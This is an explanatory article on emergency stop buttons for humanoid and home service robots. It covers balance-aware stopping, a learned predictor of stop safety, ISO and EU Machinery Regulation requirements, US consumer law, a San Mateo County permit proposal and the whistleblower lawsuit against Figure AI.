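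Braking harder nearly always shortens a wheeled robot's stopping distance, but if a humanoid halts too abruptly, the jolt can exceed what its balancing software can correct, and the robot falls. A humanoid can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. A person who presses the button at that moment will see the robot take another step, possibly towards them, and may think that the stop has failed.

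The study's test plan lists 20 to 30 trials for each of several situations, including people breaking the beam while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. So far, the researchers have reported a success rate only for the 12 radio-link cuts described earlier. The robot never fell in those trials, but with so few of them the true rate of falls could be as high as 22 per cent, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The researchers have not yet published how far the robot travels at different speeds.

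They don't claim certification for the complete robot. The G1 also had a laser scanner that stopped it for nearby obstacles, but they left this out of the safety case because they hadn't established its reliability. They tested only one task in one zone, and note that stopping mid-grasp may leave the object in an uncertain position. They tentatively compare the standstill to a category 1 stop, although a robot that keeps its power on indefinitely seems closer to category 2.

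### Predicting whether a stop will work

If some moments are worse than others for stopping, the robot could keep track of them. Sun and colleagues, who include three of the authors of the Siemens study, put the question this way: "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They define a value for every state x of the robot, meaning the positions and speeds of its body and joints:

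V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches a stable standing pose within a set time, without a failure on the way, if the stop begins in state x

A fall, a forbidden collision or a joint bent past its limit counts as a failure. In the standing pose, both feet are on the ground and the arms are raised alongside the body.

Measuring V on a real humanoid would break it many times over, so the researchers recorded a robot at work, copied its states into a simulator and triggered the stop there. Each run ended in success or failure, and a neural network learned to estimate the probability V from the results of many runs. Most states were easy to stop from and added little to the network's training, so the researchers repeatedly ran new simulations from the kinds of states where its predictions had been wrong. They then ran the trained network on a real G1.

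Besides warning of a bad moment to stop, the network can trigger a stop before anybody presses a button. If the estimated chance of staying upright falls below a chosen threshold, say 0.95, the robot begins to stop while that chance is still high. A higher threshold leaves more margin but interrupts the housework more often.

The network's worst error is to classify an unsafe state as safe. The method reduced such errors for a given amount of simulation, but the researchers limited it to a known task in a known environment. A living room changes every day, and a loose rug or a dog leaning against the robot's leg could make the estimate wrong just when the robot needs it. Ding and colleagues add that a learned probability is not a certifiable failure rate.

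### What carries over to a home without light curtains

A light curtain protects people by detecting them as they enter the robot's area, but in a home they are usually already there. The nearest equivalent would be a robot that works alone in the kitchen, with a simple door switch that makes it stand still when somebody opens the door. This would have helped the flatmate who comes home early to one of Gatsby's robots. But a person who keeps walking covers about 2 m before a robot like the G1 stops moving, which is far enough to reach it in a small kitchen. The switch also wouldn't protect a child who was hiding under the table when the door closed.

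Other parts of the factory design do not need a fence. A home humanoid can come to a balanced standstill when it loses its radio link, and stay there until somebody in the room allows it to continue. Judging by the measured stopping times, a humanoid may need another second to stop its legs even with a perfect button and a fast radio link. At 0.6 m/s, it could travel about half a metre in that time, in addition to the distance it covered while the person was reacting.

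The G1 in the study carried a cube that could be dropped without harm. If a home robot is holding a pan of hot oil, its software has to keep both the robot and the pan steady as it stops, and the study doesn't test anything similar. Carpets, thresholds and toys also make it harder to stop without falling.

A frightened person shouldn't have to choose whether the robot stands or collapses. A maker could give the household one button and let the robot work through the responses in order. It would first try to stand still. If its body leaned too far, or the balancing software stopped sending signals, the motor boards would switch to damping on their own and let the robot sink. People could cut the power completely once it was on the floor. The motor boards would need their own watchdog for this, and the maker would have to test switching between responses halfway through a fall.

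Such a button would still need to handle the case where someone's hand is caught between the robot and a worktop. A robot that stands still under power may keep squeezing the hand, while one that goes limp may pull the person down with it. The arms could go loose while the legs keep balancing, much as NimbRo's crew can push its robot's arms aside after a software stop. None of the five manuals describes a stop that does this.

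## What standards and laws require of a stop button

Selling a home robot without an emergency stop button may well be legal. ISO's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires emergency stops on most machines from 20 January 2027 but excludes many household appliances. In the United States, federal law holds companies responsible for dangerous consumer products but does not require any particular way of stopping those products.

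### Why ISO treats the button as a backup

Under the current edition of ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, a stop button may add to other protection but never replace it. That edition doesn't explain why, but an older one suggests a reason by describing the emergency stop as a backup for cases such as the failure of something else (ISO, 1996). A button also works only if somebody presses it, whereas a speed limit or a padded arm protects even a person who is asleep.

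Suppose a robot's obstacle sensor misses one person in 100, and an adult with a stop button catches nine out of ten of those misses. If the two fail independently, one person in 1,000 gets hit. If the maker leaves out the sensor because there is a button, the adult's misses are all that counts, and the figure rises to one in ten. (These numbers are illustrative, and an adult who trusts the sensor will probably pay less attention.)

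ISO also requires an emergency stop to leave other protective functions working, such as the release of trapped people and fire suppression. On a home robot, this would rule out a stop that locks the gripper around somebody's wrist with no way to open it. ISO allows the stop to trigger movements that reduce harm, such as reversing, so an arm could back away from a person after it halts.

ISO requires the machine to stop "in an appropriate manner", which can include a suitable rate of braking or a fixed shutdown sequence, so the stop doesn't have to be as abrupt as possible. A humanoid could finish its step before it stands still, provided the maker can show that the extra movement creates no new hazard.

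ISO notes that an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, but people often use it that way. Someone who presses the button and then pulls a sock out of the wheels is trusting that nobody else will reset it. Switching the robot off, and removing the battery if possible, is safer.

PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Pro Safety and regulatory reference* shows what resetting a service robot can involve. TIAGo Pro, a wheeled robot with arms, has one emergency stop button on its back, another on its base and an optional wireless one. All of them stop the motors and leave the computers and sensors on. To restart the robot, a person does the following:

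1. They twist the pressed button clockwise until it pops out.
2. They wait for a light on the robot's back to change from steady red to blinking yellow.
3. They press the button with that light, and the grippers slowly open and close.
4. They enter a command that restarts the robot's software.

Releasing the button does not start anything by itself, as ISO requires. But the grippers move before the person has entered any command, so a cup the robot was holding will probably fall to the floor. The robot also won't recover if the wireless button has run out of charge, which is inconvenient but better than running without a working stop button.

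### Stops and speed limits in ISO's standard for personal care robots

ISO 13482, from 2014, is the standard that fits home robots most closely. It takes precedence over the general emergency stop standard where the two conflict, because it covers a particular kind of machine. It applies to robots that travel at up to 20 km/h and excludes toys, medical devices and industrial robots.

ISO treats a protective stop as one of several automatic responses when a person comes close. The robot may instead change its path, slow down or limit its force. A robot that slows when a person is two metres away and stops at half a metre will interrupt its work much less than one that stops at two metres.

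The standard defines a safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a given point on the robot can reach without creating an unacceptable risk. The definition contains no number, so the maker has to work out the limit for each robot. The assessment must consider users' knowledge and physical condition, and the possibility that a person or pet may jump out in front of the robot. The gripper of a robot that feeds someone who can't turn away should therefore have a lower limit than the same gripper loading a dishwasher.

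Makers may use figures from other sources, but they must check that the figures suit the purpose. ISO notes that data on approach speeds may not apply to elderly people and children. It also warned in 2014 that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain and injury limits existed. Force limits for factory robots followed in 2016, but they cover workers, not young children.

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* is an example of such borrowing. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) lists requirements for a robot that hands objects to people, drawn partly from ISO 13482, and takes the 250 mm/s threshold from the factory standard. It words the limit in four ways:

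- The hand always moves slower than 250 mm/s.
- The hand moves slower than 250 mm/s whenever the robot is within 10 cm of the person.
- The hand is below that speed if the robot collides with anything.
- The hand is below that speed if the robot collides with the person.

All four versions use the same number, but they protect people differently. A permanent limit works even if the robot fails to detect the person. The 10 cm version lets the robot work faster when nobody is near, but someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses 10 cm in about 0.06 seconds, which leaves the robot almost no time to slow down. The last two versions don't specify how the robot should predict that it will hit someone. A maker that advertises "250 mm/s near people" should define "near" and specify which sensor detects it.

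ISO's companion report on test methods (2020) includes tests of how far a mobile robot travels during a protective stop, of its distance and speed under safety-related speed control, and of its operation on slippery floors. A buyer would learn more from a measured stopping distance than from the word "immediately".

### The revision of ISO 13482

ISO has been revising the standard for years. It registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

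The 2024 draft covers service robots in personal and professional use, so it would apply to a robot a family owns and to one a company sends to clean. ISO excludes cleaning robots that already have their own standards, such as ordinary robot vacuums. But a robot with several uses is covered if any one of them is in scope, and Tau's humanoids make beds and fold laundry as well as clean.

The draft has new or separate clauses on several matters from the earlier cases, including wireless controls, unauthorised use, restarting after a stop, moving a robot in an emergency, and commanding several robots from a single control device. The clause on single control devices would matter if a remote operator had to watch four homes at once. An annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance.

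The 2014 edition includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, whereas the draft limits its scope primarily to human safety. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still give little thought to pets.

### Balancing robots and UL 3300

ISO is also developing ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It had not published the standard by August 2026, when Ding and colleagues wrote that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed. The standard won't be written for homes, but it could still be useful for household robots if it gives engineers an agreed way to assess a stop that depends on balancing software.

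UL 3300, a standard from the American testing organisation UL, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots for consumers and businesses, so it could apply to a home robot. It is voluntary, though a retailer or insurer can insist on it. A buyer who sees a UL mark should ask which standard it refers to, because a mark for the battery or charger does not cover the stop button.

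### How often a stop function may fail

Performance levels, the reliability grades mentioned earlier, run from a (lowest) to e (highest), and each corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the robot unable to stop when it should. A broken wire that halts the robot for no reason doesn't count, because it fails in the safe direction.

The expected number of dangerous failures in a fleet of robots is

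N = n × h × λ

where n is the number of robots, h is the number of hours each one runs in a year, and λ is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. With 10,000 robots that each run for 1,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 10 million hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ | 100 to 1,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 30 to 100 |
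| c | 10⁻⁶ to just under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 to 30 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Fewer than 1 |

Level d was the default for safety functions in ISO's 2011 standard for factory robots. At the highest failure rate that level allows, the fleet would have about ten dangerous failures a year, or one for every 1,000 robots. By failure rate alone, Doosan's protective stop falls in level d and its emergency stop in level e.

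Ding and colleagues explain that earning a level requires a low failure rate and also depends on the circuit's structure, how long its parts last, the share of dangerous failures the system detects by itself, and how well it resists faults that disable two parts at once.

Shared faults limit how much a backup can help. Suppose a robot has two switches that can each cut the motor power, and each fails dangerously once in a million hours. Ding and colleagues cite a cautious assumption that 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, such as water getting into both switches. Both switches would then fail together about once in 10 million hours, however well the robot monitors them. The second switch makes the stop roughly ten times as reliable, far less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

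ISO's 2024 draft bases the required reliability of a home robot's stop on how severe the possible harm is, how likely it is, and whether the person can avoid it. Somebody who can step aside may therefore need a less reliable stop than somebody who is paralysed, even if the robot is identical. A maker that doesn't know who will live with the robot should probably assume that the person is paralysed.

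The failure rate covers only the stop function, from the signal that triggers it to the motors, and not whether anybody presses the button in time. Suppose each of the 10,000 households needs the button twice a year, and people press it too late one time in 20. That makes 1,000 late presses a year, compared with at most ten failures of a level d stop. Improving the stop to level e would prevent fewer than ten failures a year, while limiting the robot's speed enough to halve the number of late presses would prevent 500.

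An emergency stop can fail without anyone noticing until someone needs it. If a household presses the button about twice a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about three months on average. A weekly test would cut that to about half a week. Testing is easy on a wheeled robot, but on a humanoid whose stop button cuts the power, each test could make the robot fall.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

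The European Union has written many of ISO's principles into law. A machine needs at least one emergency stop device that people can see and reach quickly. The law also closely follows ISO's rules on resetting the stop, on its role as a backup and on which machines don't need one.

Several other provisions deal with problems that came up in the earlier cases.

| Situation | What the regulation requires | What it would mean for a home robot |
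|---|---|---|
| Two people have controls | Using one set locks out the others, except for stop controls | A remote operator's session could not disable the owner's stop |
| Someone has given a stop command | Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping | The robot's software could not insist on finishing the chore |
| The network fails or comes back | No hazardous situation and no unexpected start | The robot could not lurch forward when the Wi-Fi recovers |
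| A remote-controlled machine receives no validation signal within a specified time | It stops automatically and immediately | The robot would need a watchdog |
| The driver can't see enough directly | Suitable devices make up for the poor view, where necessary | The robot might need a camera that shows the area behind it |
| A change to the settings could be dangerous | The control system prevents it | An operator could not switch off a safety-related speed limit |

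The regulation does not specify the watchdog's timeout, so a maker could choose Athena's 300 milliseconds or something longer, but it would have to justify the choice in its risk assessment.

The section on emergency stops doesn't apply to the travelling function of mobile machines. Separate rules require the driver to have a main device for slowing down and stopping, plus an independent emergency device where safety requires one. On a wheeled robot with an arm, the emergency stop section would therefore cover the arm, and the travelling rules would cover the base. One button can stop both, and it should, because the person pressing it may be frightened.

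The regulation is hard to apply to legged robots. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, and an interrupted power supply must not create a hazard. A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails would struggle to meet either requirement. It might meet them if it kept enough power in reserve to crouch or sit down first, but the maker would also have to consider sudden electrical faults that leave no time for this.

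### Remote drivers and remote supervisors

The regulation distinguishes between driving a machine remotely and supervising one that works by itself. A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may guide it by remote control. A 1X Expert steering NEO would be a driver. A supervisor watches an autonomous mobile machine from a distance, though not continuously, and can give it only limited orders.

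The supervisory function allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do this only while they can see the area where the machine is moving and working, directly or through cameras, and while its protective devices are operational. An on-call operator who helped a robot fold a difficult shirt would be doing more than supervision allows. The robot would presumably have to switch to remote control first, and the rules for remote-controlled machines would then apply.

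If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. Taken literally, this rule would require a robot like Gatsby's to stop work in an empty apartment whenever it lost that function. The supervisor must also have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and receive alerts about dangerous situations. That is hard to achieve in an apartment with several rooms when the robot's cameras mostly face forwards.

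The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even when the supervisor gives the orders. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone or detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, and some machines must do both. ISO's 2024 draft does not explicitly protect domestic animals, as this rule does.

### Which home robots the regulation covers

These rules may not apply to most robots that families buy. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives, and the radio equipment directive covers practically anything with Wi-Fi. NEO has Wi-Fi and does household chores, so it would seem to be excluded if 1X sold it in Europe. A regulator or court could still decide that a walking humanoid isn't a household appliance.

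The Machinery Regulation would probably apply to a robot sold to cleaning companies, because its intended use is professional, even though it works in people's kitchens. The law might therefore require an emergency stop on a hired robot but not on a similar one that the family owns.

A separate exclusion covers research robots, but only if the maker designed them specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A trial in someone's home doesn't clearly fit that description. Hello Robot's warning that Stretch 4 is not a certified consumer device wouldn't settle whether the exclusion applies, because that depends on the robot's design and intended use as well as its label.

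An excluded appliance must still meet the general safety requirements of the radio equipment directive and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024. But these laws don't cover latching buttons, remote supervision and validation signals in the same detail, so a family would have to rely more on the maker's judgement and choice of standards.

### The start date and the 2026 amendment

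The Machinery Regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction in July 2023 moved the date to 20 January 2027. The older Machinery Directive applies until then, and shops may keep selling machines that makers lawfully placed on the market before that date.

A 2024 amendment added procedures for emergencies in the EU's internal market. The next amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), concerns artificial intelligence and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the January start date.

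EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational risk organisation, explains how the rules are changing for machines that use AI for safety, such as a camera system that recognises people and stops a robot. Such a system could have faced two overlapping sets of technical rules, one for machinery and one for AI. The European Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

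The regulation already requires a stricter assessment for machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function. A network that decides when to trigger a protective stop, and keeps learning how to do so in the customer's home, would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a network that the maker trains once and then leaves unchanged would also qualify.

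### What US law requires

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve home robots before they go on sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies must report promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can seek a recall and, after a hearing, order a company to repair or replace the product or refund its price. It can also write a mandatory standard if voluntary ones don't protect people well enough.

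These powers are broad, but they mostly apply after a problem is discovered. The act doesn't require a stop button or a speed limit. If owners reported that a robot kept walking after they pressed stop, the commission could investigate and act. The act does little to help a buyer find out beforehand whether the button works.

NEO would be a consumer product, since 1X sells it to people for use at home. A robot that a cleaning company owns and operates is harder to classify, because the customer buys only a service. OSHA's workplace rules protect the company's employees but not the customer's children.

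In summer 2026, the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, adopted a resolution on humanoid robots in commercial use. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* reports that the resolution directed staff to draft an ordinance that would require companies to buy permits before they put humanoids to work. Creating that requirement would take a separate vote on the finished ordinance.

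The proposal is mainly a way to collect information and money. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, wants to use the permits to track where companies use the robots and to help the county evaluate risks such as fires and job losses. The fees would help fund the response to lithium-ion battery fires. Mueller told KQED the legislation was not intended to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it.

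A permit of this kind wouldn't guarantee that anyone could stop the robot, but the county could easily add a line to the application form requiring the company to describe the stop control, who can use it and what the robot does afterwards. The answers would be useful well beyond the county if it published them. A county scheme for commercial use presumably wouldn't cover robots that families buy for themselves or Tau's cleanings across the county line in San Francisco.

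### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A dispute at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, concerns emergency stops. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

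According to the complaint, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee was standing beside it, narrowly missing the employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Gruendel says he then pushed for an emergency stop button to protect staff who worked near the robots, as reported in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Figure allegedly cooperated at first but later more or less abandoned the effort.

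According to the law firm DDG's account of the complaint, Gruendel recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop system and warned about the end of its safety certification work. Mike Kalil's blog post on the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists an emergency stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. It adds that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

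These accounts don't make clear whether Figure ever had a certified emergency stop or only planned to certify one. At least in Gizmodo's version, they also concern robots around Figure's own employees, so they don't show what controls a customer's robot would have.

KMJournal reports that a Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel's claims were false and that the company had dismissed him for poor performance. Gruendel says Figure gave a "change in direction" as the reason when it dismissed him on 2 September 2025. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. None of these accounts reports a ruling or a settlement, so they are evidence only of what each side claims.

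Even if Gruendel is right about the certification, a certified button would have done little for the employee beside the refrigerator, because a punch is over in a fraction of a second, before anyone could reach a button. Distance, barriers and limits on the arm's speed and force protect people better against that kind of accident. The button would have been more useful for preventing a second punch, but the certificate would have to cover what the robot's body did after someone pressed it. Ding and colleagues could not certify that part of a humanoid's stop.
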